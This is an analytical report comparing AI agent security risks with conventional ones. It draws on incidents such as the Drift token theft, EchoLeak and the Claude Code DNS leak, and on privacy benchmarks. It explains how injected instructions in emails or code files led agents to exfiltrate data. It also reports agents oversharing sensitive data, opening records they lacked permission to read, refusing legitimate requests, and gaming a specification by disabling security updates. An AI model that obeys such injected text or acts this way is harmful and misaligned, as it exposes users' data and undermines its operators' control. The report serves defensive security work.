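# When AI agent security risks reduce to conventional security and when they do not

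## What would it mean for an agent risk to reduce to a conventional one?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a file reader, an email sender, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web service. While a chatbot only answers, an agent built on the same model can approve an invoice, change a customer's account or delete a folder, so a mistake or an attack has effects outside the conversation.

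Security practitioners disagree about how much of this danger is new. One common view is that attacks on agents are familiar attacks in a new setting. Its holders pair each agent risk with an older one:

- Impersonating an agent is credential theft. A credential is the password, key or token with which a person or program proves its identity.
- Data abuse by an agent is a data breach.
- Misuse of an agent is API misuse. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another.

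If each agent risk reduces to the conventional risk it is paired with, an organisation can protect its agents with the staff, products and procedures it already has. Any agent risk that does not reduce this way leaves a gap in the organisation's defences that it has no particular reason to look for.

### Who holds the claim, and why

The bluntest statements come from the trade press and vendors. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, says that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Portnox's *Are You Overthinking AI Agent Security?* calls the work "the same discipline, applied to a new category of identity". Portnox sells access control, so the conclusion suits its business, but it also cites an example. The repair guidance for a vulnerability in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for helpdesks and internal workflows, read like an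 ordinary access-control checklist. That example is relevant to the first pair. Help Net Security's *How AI agents are turning security inside-out* is relevant to the other two, because it counts data leaks and insecure use of APIs among the existing problems that agents make worse by working at machine speed.

Government agencies hold a more careful version of this view. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". These systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. The agencies therefore advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks.

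The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used catalogues of security controls. After a workshop in April 2025, Victoria Pillitteri, a supervisory computer scientist there, wrote in NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI* that AI systems in many respects need the same controls as any other software. OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* reports her summary of the traditional view, in which AI is "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", and her advice not to start from scratch. It also reports that NIST's newer guidance is moving away from that view. TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* argues that the old principles still apply, but that organisations have to change how they apply them to agents.

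These writers give somewhat different arguments, some stronger than others. Agents consist of IT components, so they face the threats that other IT faces, but they may also face further ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners say in the same document that agentic systems are harder to secure than traditional digital systems. The argument from inherited access is stronger, because an agent can only do harm through permissions that somebody gave it, and conventional controls act on permissions. From those permissions, an organisation can tell how much damage an agent could do, but it can tell much less about what would trigger the damage. Pillitteri's point about not starting from scratch is a good reason to try the existing controls first, but it doesn't show whether they are enough.

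### How an agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file.

The model in this assistant only takes in and produces text, so ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, has to open the mailbox. The scaffolding first puts the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into the context window, the single stream of text from which the model works. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as searching the emails for the event's name. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the context window. The model then works from this longer text and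 may produce a call to open one of those emails or write a file. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

Permissions are checked when the scaffolding runs a tool. A mail server, for example, receives a request with a valid token and checks whether that token allows the action. It doesn't receive the reasoning that led to the request. People decide how much the token allows, and they often allow more than the task needs. ASD's ACSC mentions an email assistant with write access to any inbox, when summarising one person's mail needs only read access to that person's inbox.

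Most older software has no counterpart to the context window. Emails from strangers appear in the same text as the user's instructions, and the model has no reliable way to keep the two apart, so a sentence in an email can change what the assistant does next.

### The terms that security engineers already use

Conventional security has terms for most of this arrangement. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when the assistant uses its token to identify itself to the mail server. Authorisation determines what that party may do, so a token might allow reading mail but not sending it. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, which for the summary would be read access to one mailbox and write access to one file.

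A security policy states which actions a system allows, and a reference monitor enforces the policy by checking every requested action before it happens. Complete mediation is the principle that no request may bypass the reference monitor. For example, an assistant that cannot open the payroll folder with its file reader should not be able to reach it through a shell command either. An assistant that is allowed to read data may still need limits on where it sends that data. Engineers set these limits with information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where the labelled data may travel.

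The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in this base but excludes the model. On this view, the model is like any untrusted program that an operating system runs, and the system should stay secure even if the model makes the worst possible request.

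A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority for someone who lacks it. ASD's ACSC describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. Authentication does not prevent this, because the changes and approvals come from the real agent.

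Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text reaches the model through content such as a web page or an email, so the user may never see it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant much like the one above. An attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt. When the recipient asked Copilot for a summary, the prompt directed it to search for private data and encode what it found in a harmless-looking link. When the recipient clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Copilot was a confused deputy here too, but the older term only describes its position and does not explain why a sentence in a message could put it there.

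### A test in three questions

To say that one risk reduces to another is to say more than that the two look alike. It means that a team which can handle the older risk can already handle the newer one. Three questions bring this out:

1. Is the cause a flaw that conventional security already names?
2. Does the established control stop it with the same assurance?
3. Can staff detect, trace and fix the incident by established procedures?

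A risk reduces fully if the answer to every question is yes, and partly if only some answers are yes. For example, the risk of an ordinary phone app reading another app's files reduces fully. The cause would be a missing or faulty permission check. The Android sandbox controls the risk by denying direct access, whatever the app's code contains. If a bug lets the app through, engineers can reproduce it, find the faulty check and release a fix.

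An agent risk reduces to a conventional one only if the two share a mechanism as well as a name. Finch's *Why Does AI Security Feel Familiar?*, written for the penetration-testing firm Packetlabs, matches four agent flaws with four old ones, three of them taken from lists published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses. One match is a timing flaw, in which a program checks a permission, the situation changes, and the program then acts on the outdated answer. An agent that receives authorisation at the start of a job lasting hours has the same flaw, and a fresh check before each action deals with it in both settings. Another match, which Finch presents as an extrapolation, is with attackers who use only the legitimate programs already on a machine. An agent can likewise chain permitted tool calls into a forbidden result. The pattern is the same, but it doesn't identify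 the mechanism, because the agent could have chosen that chain in response to a hidden instruction, a false document or a badly worded request.

Finch's own table has a column for what is new in each case, and the post warns that existing controls are not equipped for the systems where the old flaws have reappeared. This roughly answers yes to the first question but leaves doubt about the second.

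Assurance, in the second question, means how firmly a control holds against someone trying to defeat it. A processor setting called the no-execute bit marks a region of memory as data and always prevents the processor from running anything an attacker places there. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what would happen if such a protection were probabilistic, as it is when a system relies on the model itself to refuse. Such a monitor might correctly deny access 99% of the time, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attackers can also search systematically for wording that works instead of relying on luck.

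The answer to the second question depends heavily on where the control is. A reference monitor outside the model can constrain an agent as reliably as it constrains any other program. But it needs a policy to enforce, and the right policy for an agent may not exist until the user types a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. Under least privilege, the agent could access that issue and its comment box but nothing else in the user's session. The next request needs a different policy, whereas a phone app's developer can set its permissions once, before anyone installs it.

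The third question concerns what happens after an incident. Responders normally look for a sign of intrusion, follow the logs back to a cause and remove it. In the procurement case the logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every action under its own name. According to Help Net Security, a response team then wants to know what the agent decided, why it called a particular API and which data influenced the result. Ordinary logs often contain none of this. Better records would help with part of the problem. Vinay Patel, chief security officer of the software company Zendesk, told TechRadar that an audit trail should preserve both the human who authorised an action and the agent that executed it. Security engineers use the term delegation when an agent is given authority to act for a user and both identities remain visible.

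None of the three questions concerns the size of a risk, so a risk may reduce fully to a conventional one even if an agent can make a familiar error faster, or across more systems, than an employee could. The claims that agents amplify existing risks and that they create new ones can therefore both be true, of different risks or even of the same agent.

### Why a leak is not always the same problem

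The test starts from causes because the same outcome can have very different ones. Suppose a company's salary figures reach people who should not see them, and the email assistant is involved. A thief may have copied the assistant's token and downloaded the files without the model taking any part. An administrator may have given the assistant a payroll folder that no task required, and the assistant then quoted the figures to an employee who had asked an innocent question. An email from outside may have carried a hidden instruction to send the file. Or there may have been no attack and no access setting that looked wrong. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to a NIST consultation, describes an agent barred from the personnel system that deduces salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it had permission to read.

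Revoking the token ends the first incident but doesn't address the causes of the others. Removing the payroll folder deals with the second. In the third, even if the company revokes the token, the next email will work just as well once the assistant is running again. In the fourth, there may be no intruder to find and no forbidden file in the logs. Help Net Security makes a similar observation about internally built agents, where the result "looks like a breach" but the supposed attacker was an agent operating exactly as designed.

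The same cause can also lead to different losses. An attacker with a stolen token can leak data, delete records or make a fraudulent payment, and in each case the response team revokes the token. Sorting incidents by what was lost would put these three under separate headings and all four salary leaks under one.

### NIST's division of agent risks

NIST sorted agent risks by cause in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked industry and researchers for advice. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) first sets aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as exploitable weaknesses in authentication or in the way a program manages memory. It then names three kinds of risk that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information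 About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published four days later, describes them in plainer words:

- Adversarial data: the model meets hostile content while it works, as in indirect prompt injection.
- Insecure models: the model is already unsound when the agent starts, for instance because someone tampered with its training.
- Harm without an adversary: the model's behaviour damages security although nobody has attacked it. One form is specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal and defeats the purpose. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts.

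The two NIST texts classify data poisoning differently. Data poisoning means planting corrupt examples in the material from which a model learns. The formal request lists it with prompt injection as an adversarial attack, and limits the second kind of risk to models with deliberately placed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off. The announcement lists poisoning under insecure models. Either placement is defensible, since poisoning begins with hostile data and ends with a defective model. The announcement's version is more useful for an organisation that obtains a finished model from someone else, because the poisoning happened before the organisation had any controls in place.

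NIST calls all three kinds of risk novel, but its request for information describes some of the remedies as conventional. Organisations already limit these risks with least privilege and with zero-trust design, in which no request is trusted just because of where it comes from. Other remedies are new, such as training a model to rank some sources of instructions above others. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the threats are novel and that established principles still apply once adapted. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) found that respondents most often asked for existing frameworks to be extended. NIST's description of a risk as novel therefore shows at most that the risk fails the first question, and it may still pass the second or the third.

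## Is impersonating an agent the same as stealing a credential?

One large incident fits both descriptions almost exactly. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to pose as Drift, an AI chatbot that the sales-software company Salesloft provides for corporate websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where they keep customer records. Such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one application access another without giving it anyone's password. An administrator approves the connection, an authorisation server issues a string of characters called a token, and the application attaches the token to each request. An ordinary token, called a bearer token, works for anyone who presents it.

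### The Drift theft, step by step

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which reports the findings of the incident-response firm Mandiant, the intruders started in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept code, rather than in the chatbot. They had access to that account from March to June 2025 and used personal access tokens, another kind of credential, to look for secrets there. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how they had entered the GitHub account.

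Google's Threat Intelligence Group describes the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves queried customers' Salesforce records, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They exported these in bulk and searched them for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon access keys. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not have reached other accounts at the same companies, because the tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift.

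Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline accurate to the second. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce records at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the following days they listed the types of record, counted them and checked Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Some customers had pasted secrets into their support cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

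Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare also wrote of hundreds. The true figure is uncertain because only 22 had publicly confirmed an impact by September.

None of this involved Drift's model. The thieves sent ordinary database queries from their own scripts, and the tokens would have worked equally well if Drift had contained no AI.

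### What ordinary controls would have done

Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's tokens, but the attacker had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier. The 20 August notice to customers included a request to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) noted, no mention of stolen tokens. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August.

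Short token lifetimes would have given limited protection because the thieves had also taken refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Even if the thieves had not had refresh tokens, a ten-minute access token would have lasted long enough for a three-minute export, although its expiry would have interrupted the days of exploration beforehand.

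Cloudflare now replaces its integration secrets every week. About four and a half days passed between the first login and the export, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a two in three chance of falling between them. It would have helped only if the thieves could not collect the new secret from the same place.

Narrow scopes look more promising. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which does not seem to require permission to read every support case. Limiting which IP addresses could connect might also have worked, because Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, and the thieves connected from others. But the thieves had been inside Drift's own cloud environment, and might have sent their queries from there if Salesforce had blocked other addresses.

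Another control, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), binds the token to its holder. The application signs its requests with a private key that it never sends, so a copied token is useless without the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, recommends DPoP as a defense against many kinds of token theft.

None of these controls is new or specific to AI, and several would have worked as well against the Drift thieves as against any others.

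### Users who lend agents their own credentials

Often nobody needs to steal a credential, because users give agents their passwords, API keys, tokens and session cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in), and the agent then works under the user's name. A working group of the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, calls this credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agents today in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

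The group's members report that private equity firms have let assistants log in as partners to read merger documents, and that agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports don't come from a survey, so they don't show how common the practice is, but NIST describes it as a common pattern.

An agent that logs in as an employee is impersonating that employee with permission. If it does something wrong, the logs record the action under the employee's name, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of them was responsible. Tools that look for compromised accounts also work less well, because they are designed for credentials that each belong to one actor with fairly steady habits.

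The remedy is conventional. The OpenID Foundation wants each agent to have its own credentials, linked to both the software and the person it works for, with tokens that expire within minutes for most operations. Its members had seen production systems that used tokens lasting four months for agents. Some obstacles come from AI companies. In March 2026, the group wrote that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required static API keys for direct access.

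### Impersonation and delegation in RFC 8693

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides a standard way to keep a program's identity separate from the user's. It defines how a program can trade one token for another, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the program receives some of the user's rights, and the receiving service cannot tell the program from the user within those rights. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the user.

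The specification works through a delegation in which an administrator acts for a user. With the email assistant in the administrator's place and a user called Ana, the exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token identifies Ana and the actor token identifies the assistant.
2. The server checks that both are valid. Ana's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names the assistant as a party allowed to act for her.
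3. The server issues a new token for the mail server, with Ana as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
4. The assistant presents the new token, and the mail server reads both names.

If the assistant sends only Ana's token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. The mail server would receive the following in each case:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
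| Whom the request is for (`sub`) | Ana | Ana |
| Who is acting (`act`) | absent | the assistant |
| Where the token works (`aud`) | the mail server | the mail server |
| What it allows (`scope`) | reading mail | reading mail |
| When it expires (`exp`) | in one hour | in one hour |

Delegation would solve most of the attribution problem that the OpenID Foundation describes, but it does not prevent theft. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorisation server doesn't require the requesting program to authenticate, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token firmly to the old one, so cancelling Ana's original token may not cancel the tokens that programs obtained with it.

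### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Most of the mechanisms for identifying and authorising agents already exist, but organisations have no settled way to combine them. In enterprises, OAuth can grant an agent limited access, and a framework called SPIFFE can give each running program its own cryptographic identity. NIST describes both as already addressing agents' identification and authorisation. Newer specifications build on them, for instance to carry identity between several systems.

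Consumer agents are further behind. A shop has little control over the agent a customer uses and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that FIDO, the standards body for passwordless login, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity.

NIST's own project has moved slowly. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November. The listing still describes the demonstration as planned. Two weeks before the talk, NIST published a second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management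 Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Guidance on tokens in general is more mature. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them from misuse. The guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The US government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, an official told PYMNTS (*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

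Organisations can therefore do a good deal now about stolen and shared credentials. The remaining difficulties are ones that better credentials would not remove.

### When the request comes from the real agent

In the salary leak that begins with a hidden instruction in an email, the assistant attaches its own valid token, so the mail server is right to accept it. A delegation token would also correctly name Ana, which would help an investigator later but would not prevent the leak.

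The OpenID Foundation argues that identity controls matter however good the model is, because even a model that perfectly resists prompt injection is dangerous if it has excessive privileges. That is a sound reason to limit privileges, but it doesn't make authentication useful against a hijacked agent whose privileges are reasonable for its job.

Some attacks combine agent hijacking with credential theft. The OpenID Foundation cites demonstrations in which the security firm Invariant Labs used malicious tools to extract login keys from a user's machine through the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor. Once an attacker has such a key, the rest is ordinary credential theft, and replacing the key deals with it, but the hijacking that exposed the key needs a separate remedy.

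### What one agent can verify about another

Identity is harder to interpret when the other party is also an agent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) find that the protocol protects the communication channel with established methods but verifies nothing about the agents at either end. An agent cannot learn who built the other agent, which model it runs or how its scaffolding works.

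This limit partly predates agents. A secure connection to a website doesn't show visitors what software the site runs either, but they know whose site it is and can judge the company by its reputation. Hayum and colleagues similarly want agents to have, at a minimum, verified identities from which others could infer a developer's security standards.

But an agent's behaviour also depends on what is in its context window. Two agents built on the same model can behave differently if given different instructions, and the OpenID Foundation says current systems have no standard way to represent the distinction. Even if an agent could prove exactly which model and scaffolding it used, that proof would still be valid after a hijacking that changed only its context. Hayum and colleagues accept that it may be very difficult to formally guarantee that an agent has not been hijacked. They suggest attaching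 a statement of intent to each deployment, so that others could monitor whether the agent's actions match it.

### What gets lost along a chain of agents

Ana might ask a personal agent to arrange a trip, and that agent might pass the flights to a booking agent, which contacts an airline. Under RFC 8693, the airline's token can record this chain by naming Ana, the booking agent as the current actor and, nested inside the booking agent's entry, the personal agent. But the specification requires the airline to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information.

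In practice, the airline may receive even less. The OpenID Foundation says that the last service in a chain may see only the last agent, and not the human or the agents in between. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) partly blames the lack of a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, and proposes one. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard.

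Even a complete record of names would not include what Ana asked for. A token might allow the booking agent to buy flights in her name, which would cover a flight an attacker chose as well as the one she wanted. NIST points to specifications that narrow this gap. Rich Authorization Requests allow much more detailed permissions, perhaps for a single purchase at a stated price. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the context of an authorisation along the chain and reduce the permissions at each step.

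These would help a lot if the details came from Ana. If they come from an agent that an attacker has already redirected, the token will authorise the wrong flight. Asking Ana to confirm each purchase could prevent this, but NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

### A stolen token and a hijacked agent compared

The same controls give very different results in the two cases:

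| Control | Thief with a stolen token | Hijacked agent with its own token |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Accepts a bearer token; rejects a key-bound token unless the thief also has the key | Accepts the agent, correctly |
| Source-address limits | Block requests from unfamiliar machines | Allow the request, which comes from the usual machine |
| Short lifetimes | End access at expiry, unless the thief can renew the token | Have little effect, because the agent renews its token normally |
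| Narrow scopes | Limit what the thief can reach | Limit what the agent can reach |
| Revocation and rotation | End the thief's access | Stop the agent, until it gets a new token and meets the next hostile text |
| Access logs | Can show an unfamiliar address or program | Show a known agent taking permitted actions |

Narrow permission scopes are the only defense that works equally well in both cases, because they don't depend on who is making a request or why. But the scopes must still allow the agent to do its job, so an assistant that has to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

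By the three questions, the Drift theft reduces fully to conventional security. Its cause was a stolen credential, established controls work against it as reliably as usual, and responders traced it through logs and ended it by revoking tokens. Credential sharing also has a familiar cause and control, but it fails the third question as long as logs cannot distinguish the agent from its user. An enterprise can fix that now by giving its agents their own identities, but a shop mostly cannot fix it for its customers' agents.

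For a hijacked agent, the answer to the first question is no, because its credential has no flaw and nobody has copied it. The answer to the second is mostly no, because authentication has no effect and narrow scopes only limit the damage. The answer to the third is only partly yes, because revoking the credential stops the agent but does not explain the incident or fix the weakness.

Nobody impersonates a hijacked agent, so hijacking doesn't seem to contradict the claim that impersonating an agent is the same as stealing a credential. But the claim can mislead an organisation that takes it as advice and relies on strong agent identities to recognise legitimate requests. With those identities, the organisation can verify which agent made a request and for whom, but not whether that person wanted it.

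## Is data abuse by an agent the same as a data breach?

The Drift thieves took customer records with their own scripts, without using the chatbot. Data can also leave through an agent. An outsider may use the agent to reach files they can't otherwise access, or the agent may give information to the wrong person without being attacked. Only the outsider's theft looks like a conventional data breach, and two leaks that researchers reported in 2025 show how similar the two are.

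### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would let an attacker steal an organisation's files by sending one of its employees an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as ordinary business text. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the instructions could direct it to the most sensitive details. Copilot put these details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

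Microsoft had three defenses in place: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites. The classifier missed the email because it was worded like a message to a person. The other two failed for more ordinary reasons. The filter did not catch one way of writing a link, and a Microsoft service on the approved list could pass requests on to other sites.

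Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, so EchoLeak counts as a vulnerability rather than a breach.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run shell commands on a developer's machine. It normally asks for approval before running a risky command, but it keeps a list of safe commands that need no approval. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, this list was too broad, so Claude Code could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. To exploit this, an attacker first had to get untrusted text into the context window.

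In the attack that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes, the text was an instruction in a code file for the agent to read the developer's API keys. The keys left through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. A network-testing command on the safe list looked up a name that contained the keys, which sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Version 1.0.4 fixed the vulnerability, and developers with automatic updates received it automatically.

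### An old way out and a harder way in

In both leaks, the data escaped through a conventional flaw with a conventional fix. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such attacks, had already seen the EchoLeak pattern in a dozen products. The jmason.ie blog post *Claude Code* (2025) calls the other leak "a good ol' exfiltration-via-DNS attack".

The same post argues that the way attackers get in is also old. Telephone networks once carried their control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could imitate the tones. A prompt that mixes instructions with outside text has the same weakness. The comparison describes the cause fairly but doesn't supply a remedy. A telephone company can move its control signals to a separate line, but an email assistant can't keep outside text out of its prompt because it has to read the email.

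Microsoft (2025) makes a similar division in describing its own defences. It can be certain of blocking a known route for getting data out, but detecting an injected instruction with certainty is still an open research problem. The routes it lists include images, links, tool calls and covert channels, in which an observer learns one bit of information from whether the agent used a tool at all. Each new tool may therefore add a route, and the certainty covers only the routes that somebody has thought to block.

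By the three questions, data theft through an agent reduces partly to conventional security. Each leak needed a familiar flaw, a gap in an outbound control, but it also needed hostile text that the agent took as an instruction. Official records put each leak as a whole under an older category. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, files EchoLeak under injection, and NIST files the Claude Code leak under command injection. Established controls work reliably on outbound data but not on incoming text.

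Both leaks were handled in the usual way, with a private report, a patch and a public advisory. A real theft would have been harder to trace, because an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken image in an answer that did not mention the email that triggered the leak.

### Contextual integrity

Now suppose nobody has sent a hostile email. A user asks an assistant to draft a status update for a manager. The assistant checks the user's inbox, calendar and notes, all of which it has permission to read, and mentions a medical appointment in the update.

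Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from 2004, explains what went wrong. People share information in a particular setting, and the setting has norms about where the information may go next. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, list the five parameters that describe a flow:

- the data subject, whom the information is about
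- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence

Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a question to product support.

Access control checks only who is asking and what they may do with a record. Once it has let the agent read the calendar, it can't control which entries the agent puts in the message to the manager. Rules about destinations help only a little. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from oversharing with an approved one.

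An administrator could block the agent's access to all sensitive data, but the agent may need that data for other tasks. *CIMemories*, a test of assistants with long-term memory, uses invented users with more than 100 attributes each. Any one attribute may be essential for some tasks and inappropriate for others.

Human employees face the same difficulty. Few companies have a written rule against mentioning a colleague's illness in a client update, because they expect staff to know not to. An agent with the same access must also judge what is appropriate to share.

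### How discreet are agents?

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents disclose sensitive information that a task doesn't require, using 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and GitLab. Each task came with an invented chat or email thread that contained both what the agent needed and something sensitive that it didn't. One agent, asked to approve a code change, also revealed a colleague's upcoming absence in its comment. Without special precautions, most of the models leaked sensitive information in 12% to 46% of tasks. The models appeared more careful when the researchers asked them whether a disclosure would be appropriate, so asking such questions is a poor substitute for observing agents as they carry out tasks.

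Those models are now old. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 later agents on 117 scenarios involving messages, calendars, to-do lists and shopping. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. These rates say little about everyday use, because the researchers searched for scenarios in which other models overshared. The differences between agents are more informative:

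| Agent | Included what the task needed | Leaked something inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was somewhat less useful than the other two, but this loss was far smaller than its gain in discretion. Goel and Gurevych also tried three simple interventions. These cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the scenarios that agents attempted, and made the agents more useful. Much oversharing is therefore avoidable, though none of these results guarantees that an agent won't overshare.

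### An assistant that can read everything

For example, a company might have an assistant that can read every file and answers questions from all staff. Ben, an engineer, is allowed to see project documents but not personnel files. He asks the assistant why his project went over budget. The reason is that a manager went on medical leave and the company hired an expensive contractor to replace her. The file server returns the personnel file because the assistant's account is allowed to read anything, so whether Ben learns about the medical leave depends on what the model includes in its answer.

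A conventional fix works well here. With a delegation token, the assistant can search on Ben's behalf, and the file server can refuse whatever Ben could not open himself. The personnel file then never enters the context window, so no phrasing of the question can make the assistant reveal it. In much the same way, Copilot can access only what its user can.

The fix doesn't help when the person who requests a message isn't the one who receives it. Suppose Ana, the finance director, may read personnel files, and she asks the assistant to explain the overspend to Ben's team. The assistant can use her permissions to read those files, then include their contents in a message to people who aren't allowed to see them. Fu and colleagues tested messages of this sort on 125 workplace tasks, using models from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the model, 15.8% to 50.9% of the messages disclosed something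 they should not have. The agents disclosed more to superiors than to subordinates, so they had some sense of hierarchy, though it wasn't reliable.

Permission can also depend on facts that aren't in any access list, such as whether a customer has given consent. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses 100 pairs of tasks to test whether agents check such facts. Both tasks in a pair begin with the same request, worded identically in all but two pairs, but a company record makes it permissible in one task and forbidden in the other. In 42 of the pairs, even opening a protected record can be a violation.

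GPT 6.2 Astra did best, handling both versions correctly 59.8% of the time, with Gemini 4 Neon close behind at 59.3%. Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but in about a third of the forbidden versions it opened a protected record it had no permission to read. Astra seldom did this, but it refused nearly a third of the legitimate requests. Neon's mistake is less serious than telling Ben about the medical leave, because no person has seen the record. But the record is then in the context window, where it can affect anything the agent writes afterwards.

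Zhao and Lin chose these tasks and made them harder partly by trying them on models, so the scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary work. They also wrote a separate set of tasks in advance and gave some agents a short checklist of conditions to confirm. On the 12 tasks with protected records, the checklist raised four models' success rates from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. The agents could apply a rule once they knew to look for it. Somebody still has to write the checklist, and a company that can write one may also be able to enforce part of it outside the model.

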